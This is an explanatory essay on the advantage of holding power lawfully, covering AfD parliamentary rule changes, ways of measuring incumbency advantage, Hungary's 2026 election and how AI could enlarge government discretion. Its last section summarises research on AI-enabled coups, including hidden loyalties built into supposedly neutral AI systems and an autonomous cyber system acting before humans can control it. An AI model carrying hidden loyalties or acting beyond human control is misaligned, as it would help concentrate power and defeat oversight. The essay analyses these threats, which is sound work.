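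The AfD then proposed its own rule change, which would let the largest group also provide a vice-president, according to *Jetzt offiziell* (2026), a live report by the right-wing weekly Junge Freiheit. Deutschlandfunk's *AfD-Politiker Rausch zum Landtagspräsidenten gewählt, auch Vizeposten geht an AfD* (2026) reports that the house elected an AfD vice-president that afternoon by 44 votes to 38, so the motion evidently passed.

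The vote for minister-president is due in December. Until then, the CDU's Sven Schulze leads a caretaker government, according to ZDFheute's *So lief die erste Sitzung des neuen Landtags*. The vote can wait that long because it has no deadline, but the AfD chose the date itself and is using the time to look for partners. The third ballot requires only a majority of the votes cast, and in *Neuer Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt erstmals zusammengekommen* (2026), dts expects the AfD's candidate to win then, with the BSW abstaining. He would still need help or an absence on the other side, because a vote on strict party lines would end 39 to 39.

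### Protecting the equal chance or closing it

The argument for these changes is that the equal chance is a chance to win a majority. A party with 32 of 88 seats has not won one, and the other 56 members may prefer someone else to chair their debates. The changes took no votes or seats from the AfD. The obstruction in Thuringia also showed that a partisan chair can disrupt a parliament's work even in a single day. Any party that fears an unfair government also benefits from having judges on the Federal Constitutional Court whom that government cannot easily replace.

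The first objection to these changes is their timing. The parties in Thuringia and Saxony-Anhalt accepted the old rules while they benefited from them, and changed them when the AfD was about to benefit or already had. Beck's criticism that the Prussian coalition's timing in 1932 weakened its moral position applies here too. AfD voters can reasonably conclude that their opponents treat parliamentary custom as binding only when they like the outcome. Each change also gives the AfD an excuse to change rules in its own favour.

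It helps to ask separately what each change denies to a party that is merely the largest and to one that has a majority.

| Change | Effect on the largest party without a majority | Effect on a party with a bare majority |
|---|---|---|
| Thuringia, September 2024 | It loses the sole right to nominate the president | None, since it can elect its own candidate |
| Basic Law, December 2024 | None | It can no longer add judges or shorten their terms |
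| Saxony-Anhalt, April 2026 | It faces other candidates if its first nominee fails | None, since it can elect its own candidate |

Both states made it harder to win an office with only a plurality, but by this measure neither ended the AfD's chance of winning power. Saxony-Anhalt also kept a final ballot that could bring a minority government to power, whereas the Prussian coalition had abolished such a ballot.

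The December amendment needs a stronger defence because it restricts future majorities, and the parties that passed it had also chosen the sitting judges. A new majority could still lower the two-thirds requirement for electing judges and fill vacancies as terms end. The Bundestag elects eight of the sixteen judges, so in four years a majority would replace about three of them, or a few more if some reach the age limit. This slow turnover would delay its control of the court but not prevent it. The amendment also binds the parties that passed it equally, and it protects the court, which a later opposition would need. Those are good reasons to accept the amendment, although it would have been more convincing ten years earlier, when nobody could tell whom it would hinder.

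In Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, where the AfD also became the largest group in 2026, the parliament broke with custom and re-elected its Social Democratic president by 39 votes to 31. Deutschlandfunk's *Mecklenburg-Vorpommern* (2026) reports that the Social Democrats, Left and Greens also introduced fines for members, including one for a gross violation of the order or dignity of the house. That rule applies to all members, but "dignity" is an indeterminate concept, and the parliament's presiding officers interpret it. Depending on how they use it, the rule may strengthen the premium more than any rule on nominations.

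### Do the established parties control the referee?

Established parties choose the constitutional judges and write the rules on party funding. The two-thirds majority needed to elect a judge stops any one party from filling the court, but it also encourages the larger parties to share out the nominations, as they have for decades. No judge has come from an AfD nomination. The established parties also set the terms on which new parties can stand. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, a party with at least five members in the Bundestag or a state parliament needs no supporting signatures, while others need up to 2,000 for each state list.

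Lipphardt also criticizes the judges, who began by forbidding the state to treat parties differently but came to accept and then require a "graded" equality. For example, larger parties may get more free airtime from public broadcasters before an election. This rewards parties for having won before. Lipphardt argues for strictly equal treatment.

The court's record is the best reply to the charge that its judges simply serve the parties that chose them. In Bundesverfassungsgericht (2004), it struck down a rule that made party funding depend on results in three states, because this disadvantaged parties active in only one. It ruled for the AfD in cases against Wanka, Seehofer and Merkel. In 2023 it ruled for the AfD again, over public money for party-affiliated foundations. A case note, Alpmann Schmidt (2023), explains that this funding affected political competition enough to require a separate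 statute, but the Bundestag had been granting it through the budget. The judges also do not need the parties to reappoint them, because they serve only one term.

But the court can only review the rules, and the established parties then write new ones. After the foundation ruling, the Bundestag passed a statute that requires a foundation to support the free democratic basic order, which gives the interior ministry another vague term to apply. The political scientist Michael Koß has said that the court has to push the established parties to act at all. That seems a fair description of how the court limits the premium, since it removes particular advantages after someone sues.

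Some critics worry instead that the judges have too much power. Koß cites the jurist Florian Meinel, who writes of the court "neutralising" majority rule in parliament. In Voigt's volume, Sebastian Huhnholz reports that Ingeborg Maus, a political theorist who opposed Schmitt, drew on his book to attack an almost religious reverence for the court. Schmitt had predicted something similar, but the cases on parties support him only in part. Most of them left the majority free to pursue its policies but stopped it from using public money, office or election law against its rivals.

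### Parties the constitution excludes

A second objection is that the Basic Law denies an equal chance to parties hostile to it. The Socialist Reich Party's voters obeyed the law and still had their party banned, so they can argue that the state never meant to let them win.

Treating the equal chance as a bargain answers the charge of inconsistency, as it did for Weimar. Under German law, a party also keeps its full right to an equal chance until judges take it away, even if there are good grounds for suspecting it. The AfD won its cases against three members of the federal government who regarded it as a danger to democracy, and the court did not let them use the state's resources to act on that opinion.

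The objection is harder to answer when it concerns who brings the case, because only the government and the two chambers can ask the court to ban a party nationwide, and the party's rivals control all three. They can also decide not to apply, or wait until an application suits them. Judges can reject a bad application, but they cannot change which party the applicants choose to target.

The timing of a ban is also a problem. Since 2017, a party must have some prospect of achieving its aims before the court can ban it. This protects harmless extremists, but it also means that a ban becomes possible only once many people support the party. The court can exclude a party from funding earlier, when the party may have little funding to lose. A party with 43.8 per cent of the vote in one state would have little trouble meeting the 2017 requirement, but the court would still have to judge its aims,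 and a ban would take away the party those voters chose.

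## How large the incumbent's advantage is in practice

The AfD more than doubled its vote in Saxony-Anhalt in 2026, while its rivals held every ministry in the state. Holding office doesn't guarantee victory, so the size of the premium matters. The premium is the difference between a party's chance of winning the next election as the incumbent and the chance it would have in opposition if it were equally popular. Nobody can observe a party in both positions at once, so researchers have used three methods to estimate the premium. The results differ a good deal, mainly because each method picks up different parts of it.

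### Three ways to measure the advantage

The simplest way to measure the incumbent's advantage is to count how often incumbents lose. The political scientist Adam Przeworski compiled national elections around the world from 1788 to 2008 and found that incumbents lost only about one in five. Over the same period, power changed hands through 544 elections and 577 coups.

Such a count includes everything that helps a government win, from rally bans and subsidies to outright fraud. Its main weakness is that it also includes popularity. A government that voters re-elect because it ended a recession looks the same in the data as one that locked up its opponents. The count also misses any advantage too small to change the result. If an opposition party loses 25 days of campaigning to an unlawful ban and wins anyway, the data show the turnover but not the ban.

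Economists separate the effect of holding office from that of popularity by comparing parties that barely won a seat with parties that barely lost one, a method called regression discontinuity. A party that won with 50.1 per cent of the vote was hardly more popular than one that lost with 49.9 per cent, and chance might have reversed the results. If the narrow winners then do much better at the next election, holding the seat is the likely reason. David Lee (2008) applied this method to US House elections between 1946 and 1998 and found that narrowly winning a seat raised a party's vote share there at the next election by about 8 percentage points. Yogesh Uppal (2009) found the opposite effect in Indian state elections, where narrow winners did worse the next time than narrow losers.

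This is the cleanest of the methods, but the least informative about Schmitt's premium. Members of Congress gain staff, publicity and easier fundraising, but they can't ban a rally or give orders to the police. Both candidates in a district also live under the same national government, so comparing them misses most of what that government can do to its rivals. Researchers can't easily apply the method to whole governments because national elections are few and rarely close.

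Expert ratings come closer to what Schmitt described, because experts can judge how officials use vague powers, whether courts act in time and who controls the broadcasters. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way studied 35 countries between 1990 and 2008 where elections were real but unfair. They called a playing field uneven when incumbents abused the state to get far better access to money, media or the law, and this seriously hampered their opponents. By 2008, fewer than half of the countries had become democracies.

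V-Dem, a research project based in Gothenburg, asks several experts on each country to score hundreds of questions, then uses a statistical model to adjust for strict and lenient raters. Its 2025 report classed 56 of 179 countries as electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are not fully free and fair. Hungary had been one since 2018.

An expert's score can't be converted into votes, however, and experts know who won, which may affect how fair they think the contest was. Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) pointed out that expert ratings showed democracy declining worldwide over the previous decade, while more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lost, showed little change. Researchers at V-Dem replied that such measures miss subtler restrictions. Both sides may be right, because governments can skew elections further in their own favour and still lose as often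 as before if they have also become less popular.

### What an advantage does over several elections

Schmitt's minority has to decide whether waiting makes sense, and for that it needs to look beyond the next election. Suppose the challenger wins each election with chance *p*, whatever happened in the others. It loses all of *n* elections with chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one turnover is

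1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Challenger's chance in each election (*p*) | Chance of at least one turnover in four elections | Elections needed for at least an even chance of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 4 |
| 0.05 | 19% | 14 |

With an election every four years, someone who first votes at 18 would be 70 at the fourteenth.

The same advantage does more damage to a challenger that is already weak. If the incumbent cuts *p*, the challenger's chance of winning each election, from 0.5 to 0.35, the chance of a turnover within four elections falls from 94 to 82 per cent. If it cuts *p* by the same 15 points from 0.2 to 0.05, the chance of a turnover falls from 59 to 19 per cent. Unfairness that a strong opposition can tolerate may therefore remove most of a weak opposition's reason to wait for a later election.

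Przeworski's average corresponds to *p* = 0.2, but it would be a mistake to apply that figure to every country, because an average can hide large differences between them. Suppose half of all countries hold real contests with *p* = 0.4, and in the other half the challenger can never win. The average is still 0.2, but only 44 per cent of the countries would have a turnover within four elections.

The formula also assumes that *p* stays constant. An incumbent can use each term to add to its advantage. If *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3 and then 0.2 over four elections, the chance of at least one turnover is 83 per cent rather than 94. But governments also lose support as scandals accumulate and voters blame them for the economy, which may raise *p* over time. Przeworski also found that countries that had already changed governments through elections were more likely to do so again.

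### When parties hold back

In the pre-emption model, an incumbent acts first because it fears what a rival would do after winning. *Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine 2021) argues that fear can also restrain both sides. It studies electoral tilting, in which a governing party uses lawful means, such as redrawing districts, to improve its odds without abolishing elections. A party that does this has to expect its rival to do the same after returning to office. The law limits how far each party can tilt elections, and so determines how much retaliation each has to fear.

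One model predicts that parties will refrain from tilting elections in their own favor if the law gives both about the same room to do so. If one party has much more room, the other's threat to retaliate no longer deters it, and restraint breaks down.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose parties A and B each expect to govern before three of the next six elections. Either both refrain from tilting elections in their own favor, or both do it whenever they govern. Tilting an election raises the governing party's chance of winning by some number of percentage points and lowers the opposition's by the same number. It also harms each party, through lawsuits and angry voters, as much as losing 1 point would.

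| Points the governing party can gain at each election | Total for A over six elections | Total for B over six elections |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for A, 5 for B | 15 − 15 − 6 = −6 | 15 − 15 − 6 = −6 |
| 5 for A, 2 for B | 15 − 6 − 6 = +3 | 6 − 15 − 6 = −15 |

When both parties have equal room to tilt, tilting leaves both worse off, so both have reason to refrain. But A gains by tilting if it has more room than B. B then has much more to lose than in the equal case, but it can't retaliate enough to deter A.

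Deterrence also depends on turnover. If A expects to govern before five of the six elections, it comes out ahead by 25 − 5 − 6 = 14 points even when the law gives both parties the same room. Turnover is the main difference from the pre-emption model, where a party that loses may be shut out for good and so never be able to retaliate.

A constitution can come to give one party more room than another to tilt elections in its favour, even if nobody designed it to. Helmke and colleagues apply their model to the United States since the civil rights era. American law bars legislatures from restricting people's rights because of the party they support, but it allows gerrymandering, the drawing of districts for partisan advantage, which can dilute the votes of people who live close together in cities. It also allows identity checks at the polls and voting bans on former prisoners, which reduce access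 to voting mainly for poorer and minority voters. When these groups were more evenly divided between the parties, such measures hurt both parties. As the groups became more concentrated in the Democratic party, the same laws let Republicans tilt elections further with less fear of retaliation.

The three researchers support this with data from the states, but they don't claim to rule out other explanations. A party may also hold back because its members think tilting is wrong, which looks the same as deterrence from the outside.

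Fear of retaliation doesn't always stop a party from tilting the rules, even when the other side does retaliate. In August 2025, Texas Republicans redrew the state's congressional districts to gain up to five seats. That November, California's voters approved a new map meant to win the Democrats about as many. To do so, they had to set aside the map drawn by the state's independent commission. The commission had limited what California's Democrats could do, and Texas had no such limit. This fits the prediction about unequal room to act, but one exchange can't show how often the threat of retaliation prevents a party from tilting the rules.

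The model applies to countries where parties largely keep to an established constitution. Helmke and Paine (2022), in *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies*, warn that parties can use constitutions themselves against democracy. In Hungary, the governing party went further than the American model allows for, because it had enough seats to rewrite the constitution and so set its own limits.

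### The Hungarian election of April 2026

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026, with a two-thirds majority for most of that time. They used that majority to replace the electoral system through the prescribed procedure. On 12 April 2026 they lost to Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar, who had left Fidesz two years earlier.

International observers had no doubt that the field was uneven. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), by the election office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, found that candidates could campaign freely but that there was "no level playing field". Much of what its observers describe matches the advantages Schmitt listed:

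- *Vague terms.* Since 2022 the government had held extra powers under a "state of danger" that it justified by the war in Ukraine. It issued many decrees unrelated to the war. One, in February 2026, effectively blocked several court cases about the taxation of towns run by the opposition.
- *The benefit of the doubt.* Members whom the governing parties had elected or appointed dominated the National Election Commission. It refused on technical grounds to consider half of the cases brought before the election, and Tisza's delegate had no vote.
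- *Delay.* Higher bodies frequently overturned decisions about the campaign and the public media, some of them close to election day.

The government could also distribute public money to its own advantage. Hispán (2026), in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, reports for the Council of Europe's parliamentary observers that the state was the country's largest advertiser and favoured friendly outlets. On the public channel M1, the government and Fidesz together received about 65 per cent of news airtime, mostly neutral or positive, while Tisza received 29 per cent, mostly negative. Parliament had abolished the limits on campaign spending in June 2025. A German court would probably have stopped some of the government's publicly funded messages under the 1977 rule, but Hungary had exempted state communication from its campaign rules in 2018.

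Tisza won anyway, with 53.2 per cent of the list vote to 38.6 per cent for Fidesz. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) gives the final count as 3,385,890 votes to 2,458,337. Turnout was 79.6 per cent. The previous record since 1990 was 70.5 per cent in 2002, according to the statistical office's *Országgyűlési választások Magyarországon* (KSH, 2026).

### What the rules did to the party that wrote them

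Hungarians elect 106 of their 199 members of parliament in single-member constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and the other 93 from national party lists. Many countries with mixed systems use the list seats to compensate parties that lost in the constituencies. In 2011 Fidesz changed Hungary's rules so that the winners receive compensation too.

In Hungary, a party that wins a constituency also has its surplus votes there added to its national list. Suppose Tisza's candidate wins with 30,000 votes and Fidesz comes second with 20,000. Fidesz's list receives its 20,000 losing votes. Tisza needed only 20,001 votes to win the seat, so its list receives the other 9,999. OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw, calculates that without the winners' surplus votes, Fidesz would have missed its two-thirds majority in each of the previous three elections.

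The table compares the number of seats each party won with its strictly proportional share of the 199 seats. The 2022 vote share comes from the Centre for European Reform (2026). The 2022 constituency count comes from Reuters, as reprinted in Report's *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026).

| Party and election | Vote share | Constituencies won | Seats won | Proportional share | Difference |
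|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidesz, 2022 | 53% | 87 | 135 | 105 | +30 |
| Tisza, 2026 | 53.2% | 96 | 141 | 106 | +35 |
| Fidesz, 2026 | 38.6% | 10 | 52 | 77 | −25 |

Tisza won almost the same share of the vote as Fidesz had four years earlier, but gained slightly more from the system. Most of the gain came from the constituencies. Tisza won 96 of them, so it needed only 37 of the 93 list seats for a two-thirds majority, and it won 45. Ground News' *Tisza did not need the winner's compensation that previously helped Fidesz* (2026), a summary of a report in the Hungarian weekly HVG, says that Tisza would have had that majority without winner compensation.

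A rule that magnifies the lead of whichever party comes first helps the party that wrote it only while that party keeps winning. In the terms of the deterrence model, the rule gives both parties the same room, so it hurts the party that wrote it after a defeat. Other rules helped Fidesz in particular. Its supporters tended to live in smaller constituencies, where each vote counted for more. Hungarians without an address in the country, most of them in Romania and Serbia, could vote by post, and about 84 per cent of those who did in 2026 chose Fidesz. But postal votes brought the party only one extra seat. Redistricting had also taken two constituencies from Budapest in 2024, but Tisza won all 16 that remained and most of those elsewhere.

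Before the election, OSW reported simulations in which Tisza needed a lead of about 3 percentage points for a majority, while Fidesz could have won one with a near tie. This gap measures one part of the incumbent's advantage, the translation of votes into seats. A 3-point hurdle changes who wins only if the challenger leads by less than that, and Tisza led by 14.6. The simulations also suggested that Tisza would need a lead of about 17 points for two-thirds of the seats, against 13 for Fidesz. Tisza passed two-thirds by eight seats with its 14.6-point lead, so the simulations overstated its handicap at that level.

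### What one defeat can show

Fidesz had built its system to beat a divided opposition whose support was mostly in the cities. German Marshall Fund's *Magyar Beat Orbán at His Own Electoral Game* argues that Magyar won by avoiding both weaknesses. He toured hundreds of towns and villages and appealed to voters across party lines instead of allying with the existing opposition. Several parties stood aside for him, and only five parties submitted national lists, the fewest since 1990. The rules that disadvantaged small parties probably helped his party, Tisza, by giving those parties another reason to withdraw.

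High inflation, failing public services and a 2024 scandal over a pardon had also made the government unpopular well before the campaign. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), written with other Hungarian civil society groups, says the system depended on continually showing that most of society supported it, and collapsed when economic crises made that impossible. Pro-government outlets made up more than 80 per cent of the country's traditional media, but this advantage did not extend online, where Tisza's candidates reached two to three times as many people as Fidesz politicians, who posted twice as much.

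The election shows that an opposition can overcome a strongly tilted field, but it gives little evidence of how often. Fidesz won three elections under its own rules, in 2014, 2018 and 2022, and lost the fourth. If the opposition's chance of winning had been 0.5 each time, the probability of this exact sequence would have been 6 per cent. At 0.2 it would have been 10 per cent, and at 0.05 it would have been 4 per cent. These probabilities are too close together to tell from four elections which chance is nearest the truth.

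Tisza's 14.6-point lead doesn't measure the premium either. The party won it despite years of biased news and state-funded campaigning, and nobody knows how large it would have been without them. Hispán writes that voters' success in overcoming an uneven field "does not make that playing field acceptable". An opposition with the same complaints but a 2-point lead would probably have lost.

Hungary also kept the conditions that make such a victory possible. Tisza could field candidates everywhere and hold its rallies, ODIHR found almost no fault with the counting, and Orbán conceded on election night. Schmitt imagined a majority that closes the legal route to power once it has used it. Fidesz made that route harder for its opponents but never closed it, so the result doesn't show what an opposition can do where the police ban its meetings or arrest its members of parliament, as in Germany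 in 1933.

Fidesz lost the election but kept some influence over how the state applies the law. The seven elected members of the National Election Commission hold office until September 2031 unless parliament changes the law. Verfassungsblog's *Péter Magyar's Cincinnatus Moment* (2026) notes that many other senior officials also have very long terms, and describes them as a more serious obstacle for Magyar than the laws, which he has the votes to change.

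Most of the advantage of holding power lawfully has passed to Tisza, which now has a two-thirds majority like the one Fidesz used. Fidesz has 52 seats, too few to block a constitutional amendment, so it can't do much to deter the new government. By mid-June 2026 Tisza had ended the state of danger and limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which restricts Magyar too. But Hispán's list of early measures includes no change to the electoral system, which gave Tisza 35 more seats than its proportional share.

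## What AI could add to discretion, presumption and enforcement

Each part of the premium depends on people to decide what a vague term covers, deal with the complaint, or carry out the order. People are slow and expensive, and sometimes they refuse. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of their work, such as reading millions of social media posts or finding one face in a crowd. If a government uses it this way, the premium could grow without any change in the law.

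In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a University of Minnesota law professor who used to work in the Justice Department, describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the American presidency. He does not mention Schmitt, and the application of the premium's three parts to AI is this reference's own, but four of the mechanisms fit them fairly well. Emergencies that never end would widen the government's discretion. Opaque national security systems would make its acts harder to dispute. Automated enforcement would remove delay, and closer control of officials would secure the obedience enforcement needs. The fifth mechanism, flooding the public with government messages, is closer to the advertising that the German court restricted in 1977.

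His lecture is a forecast, although he thinks today's technology, or that of the next few years, would be enough.

### One vague term applied to everyone

In the rally case, the minister interpreted "public order" for one party after one fight. With a system that could read every police report and planned speech, she could apply her interpretation to the whole country overnight. If each side had planned 200 rallies, she could also compare how several interpretations would apply to them before choosing one.

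| What the minister counts as a danger to public order | Opposition rallies banned | Government rallies banned |
|---|---|---|
| Someone was hurt at an earlier rally in the same hall | 3 | 2 |
| The police expect a counter-demonstration | 41 | 44 |
| The speaker has called a law or a court illegitimate | 88 | 6 |

None of these readings names a party. Her lawyers could always have written the third one, but she would have had to guess whom it would hurt. American legislators already use software similarly, to compare possible district maps by the seats each is likely to produce.

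The closest thing to a real case is the American government's search for foreign students who had protested against Israel's war in Gaza. On 6 March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review student visa holders' social media accounts for sympathy with Hamas. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* (2025), which summarises the Axios report, officials also planned to search internal databases, news reports and lawsuits by Jewish students.

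The law gave officials wide latitude. The secretary of state can have a foreigner deported for lawful speech if he personally determines that the person's presence would compromise a "compelling" foreign policy interest. He can also revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion".

In *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a federal judge in Massachusetts described how the search worked (Young, 2025). Investigators in the homeland security department had to go through about 5,000 names, mostly from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Their usual team could not handle so many, so the department borrowed analysts from its counterterrorism, counterintelligence, cyber and trade units. The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5 per cent of the names. They were looking for support for terrorist organisations,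 among other things, but nobody told them what counted as support.

People did the searching that Young describes, so his findings cannot show how much AI contributed, if anything. The search was limited by staff time. Analysts reading students' posts were unavailable for counterterrorism, and even with the extra staff the department covered only a tiny fraction of the more than one million foreign students in the country. AI would greatly reduce the analyst time such a search takes.

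It would also produce many mistakes. Suppose a system reviews 1,000,000 visa holders, of whom 1,000 have supported a terrorist group on some agreed definition. It finds 950 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, which is 9,990 people. About 91 per cent of the 10,940 people on its list are innocent. Officials would have to admit these mistakes under a precise legal standard, but under a vague one they can widen the definition until it covers more of the list.

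In August 2026 Judge Noël Wise of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026) that both powers are unconstitutional when the government uses them against protected speech, partly because they are too vague for anyone to know what they forbid. She wrote that the phrase about a compelling foreign policy interest "means whatever the sitting Secretary of State decides it means". The secretary, Marco Rubio, had described his own standard as partly "a little bit of common sense", and said he would not revoke a visa over complaints about paper straws.

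Wise's ruling supports Schmitt's view of the nature of such terms. It also supports his critics' view of the remedy, since a court did reject the government's use of them, but the ruling came almost a year and a half after the arrests began. NOTUS's *Judge Rules Rubio's Efforts to Deport Students Violated Their Right* (2026) reports that Wise did not order the government to stop its deportation threats, because only the Supreme Court can block that provision.

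Foreign students can't vote, so the campaign took no votes from a rival party, but it discouraged criticism from more people than were arrested. The *Stanford Daily*, a student newspaper, said in its lawsuit that foreign students were afraid to write for it. People who think a machine may read everything they publish have reason to be careful even if no official ever looks at their names.

AI could also change the choice of whom to prosecute. Rozenshtein worries that the government will detect and punish every breach of the law, including small ones that Congress expected prosecutors to ignore. A political rival would be worse off if the government detected every breach but punished only some. Suppose two parties each have 1,000 local branches, and 300 on each side have made a minor error in their spending reports. Inspectors who can check 40 branches will find about 12 errors. A system that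 reads all the reports will find 600, and a minister can then prosecute only the 300 branches of the opposing party, with sound legal grounds in each case.

"Emergency" is the most open-ended of these vague terms. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force in the United States, and expects AI-assisted attacks from abroad to provide a permanent reason to declare more. He adds that the president's AI systems may soon assess the threats. A government could then cite its software's estimate as evidence of an emergency that expands its powers. This is still a prediction, and American courts have sometimes rejected emergency claims, including several after the attacks of September 2001.

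Software could also reduce discretion. A system that applied one published standard to every rally would be more predictable than 400 police chiefs each using their own judgment. If the standard were secret, applying it consistently would not help organizers plan.

### Decisions that are hard to dispute

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much people will accept from an official calculation, even a simple one. From 2016 to 2019 the welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the yearly income in their tax records. When it lacked fortnightly figures from employers, it divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

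Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year, so the student seems to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, and the agency demands money back. To disprove the debt, the student has to find payslips that may be several years old.

Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia said when he approved a settlement in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. It had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 (88 per cent) of them.

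A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised against the method in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal started ruling that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The department kept sending demands and did not appeal, so no higher court considered the method. The department conceded the point only in November 2019, after one of the debtors, Deanna Amato, had sued it in the Federal Court.

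Robodebt is good evidence of how the presumption of legality works, although it used ordinary automation and was not aimed at a political opponent. The agency claimed debts it could not prove, left people to disprove them, and collected from most of them before any court had ruled on the method.

A debtor who knew about the averaging could at least find the mistake by hand. Many AI systems reach a result through billions of numerical settings, and even their designers cannot fully explain a particular output. Rozenshtein borrows the term "double black box" from the law professor Ashley Deeks for cases where such a system is also kept secret for national security reasons. A judge then has no explanation of the result and no access to the evidence behind it.

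In the earlier example of a hundred disputes, the government won ten because of the presumption. If the opposition cannot examine the system that produced the evidence, the government will win more disputes this way. The number could rise from ten to 30, for example, without any change to the burden of proof.

Claims can gain authority by passing through several offices, even without AI. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial evidence reveals concerted effort to deport noncitizens for their political speech*, this happened in the files on five students that a court released in January 2026. Analysts repeated unvetted allegations from groups such as Canary Mission, referral letters to the State Department largely repeated the analysts' reports, and memos then recommended deportation. The institute helped bring the case, so it isn't neutral, but Young's findings support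 it on at least one point. A letter about Yunseo Chung, a permanent resident, cited the distribution of Hamas flyers at a protest she had attended, though nobody had alleged that she handed any out. If the first allegation had been a score from an AI system, the later offices would have had even less to check.

Young responded in January 2026 by reversing the presumption. According to *International students and freedom of speech, 2*, part of a visa guide by the American Institute of Physics, the court will presume that immigration action against a member of the organisations that sued is retribution for speech unless the government brings clear evidence that it is not. A legislature could have written this kind of rule for the rally ban. But Young's rule protects only members of those organisations, and an official who relies on an AI system may well offer its output as the clear evidence.

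Automated decisions can be easier to challenge together because they repeat the same mistake, whereas officials can make different mistakes that each need a separate appeal. Robodebt used the same flawed method hundreds of thousands of times, so when the government conceded one case, all the others lost their legal basis.

### Orders that take effect before anyone can object

In the spring of 2025, the American immigration agency ended the official records that thousands of foreign students needed to show lawful status, after the students' names came up in a search of a federal crime database. Officials told a court that they had searched about 1.3 million names and found roughly 6,400 matches. Many students sued, and the agency restored the records within weeks.

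The search was simple database matching, and the courts reacted quickly. But the agency's later policy, quoted in AIP's *Developments following reactivations*, still lets officials end a record "with immediate effect" once the State Department has revoked the visa. A student can therefore lose both the visa and the record before a judge has looked at either decision.

Faster drafting would change the result of the rally case. The party lost 20 of its 25 campaign days when the minister needed a day to replace each suspended ban. If software drafts the next order before the court has ruled on the last, the party has no free day between bans and loses all 25.

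The minister could also replace her national ban with a separate order for each of 300 towns, all issued on day 5. A court can join cases that raise the same issue, so she would want different grounds for each town, such as a narrow street in one and an old threat in another. Writing 300 sets of reasons used to take a large staff of lawyers, but a language model can draft them in an afternoon. Suppose the court hears ten cases a day from day 9 and suspends the order in each. By the vote on day 30, it has suspended 210 of the 300 orders.

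| Orders | Average campaign days lost in each town |
|---|---|
| One national ban, suspended on day 9 | 4 |
| 300 local bans, with ten suspended each day from day 9 | 17 |

The party wins every case that the court hears and still loses about two-thirds of the 25 days. A court could prevent this by suspending the practice as a whole. According to Immi-USA's *Federal Court Suspends Tech Researcher Immigration Policy* (2026), an American judge did something similar on 14 July 2026, when he temporarily stopped a policy that officials had used to deny or revoke the visas of technology researchers and fact-checkers. Because he ruled on the policy, the researchers did not have to win one case at a time. To do the same in the rally case, the court would have to recognise that 300 orders with 300 different reasons amount to one policy.

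Rozenshtein imagines a more extreme case in which a foreign system probes the American power grid at 3:47 in the morning. Within three minutes, an American system detects the probe, classifies it as hostile and attacks foreign military networks. An officer learns of it at 3:51 and the president at breakfast. The system acts too fast for the president or anyone else to control it. A faster system enlarges an incumbent's premium only if it does what the incumbent wants.

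### Officials who can no longer refuse

Officials obey for reasons of their own, as Günther objected to Schmitt, but several writers now argue that AI could make their obedience unnecessary.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the argument in 2025 in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report for a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They consider systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as planning, weapons design and cyberattack. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies could use such systems to seize power, they argue, even in established democracies. They name three dangers:

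- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone.
- Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others believe to be neutral.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

*AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. If machines can replace these people, a ruler no longer has to persuade or pay them.

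Schmitt's premium is the advantage a government has from holding power lawfully, whereas a coup breaks the law. But an AI workforce that never refuses orders is a danger even when the orders are lawful. It would enforce a ban on rallies as readily as it would surround a parliament, and the ban is much easier to defend in public.

Rozenshtein makes a similar point about ordinary administration. He recalls President Truman's prediction that his successor, General Eisenhower, would give orders and find that nothing happened. Civil servants can delay an instruction, misread it or quietly ignore it. One president cannot watch nearly three million employees, but Rozenshtein thinks AI could. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, set up by President Trump to cut the federal bureaucracy, used Meta's language model Llama 2 to sort employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation.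 It later used AI to assess whether their work was essential.

That much has happened, and Rozenshtein predicts that a president could then train a model on his speeches and orders and use it to check every government memo against his wishes. In a follow-up, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect AI to come for the federal workforce "sooner or later".

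Replacing even some officials with software could make an order much more likely to get through. Suppose an order must pass through 20 officials, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of blocking it. It gets through with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. If software that never refuses replaces 18 of them, the probability rises to 0.9², or 81 per cent. In practice, officials influence each other, so their refusals tend to come together or not at all. One refusal also may not stop an order, because a government can often find someone else to do the job.

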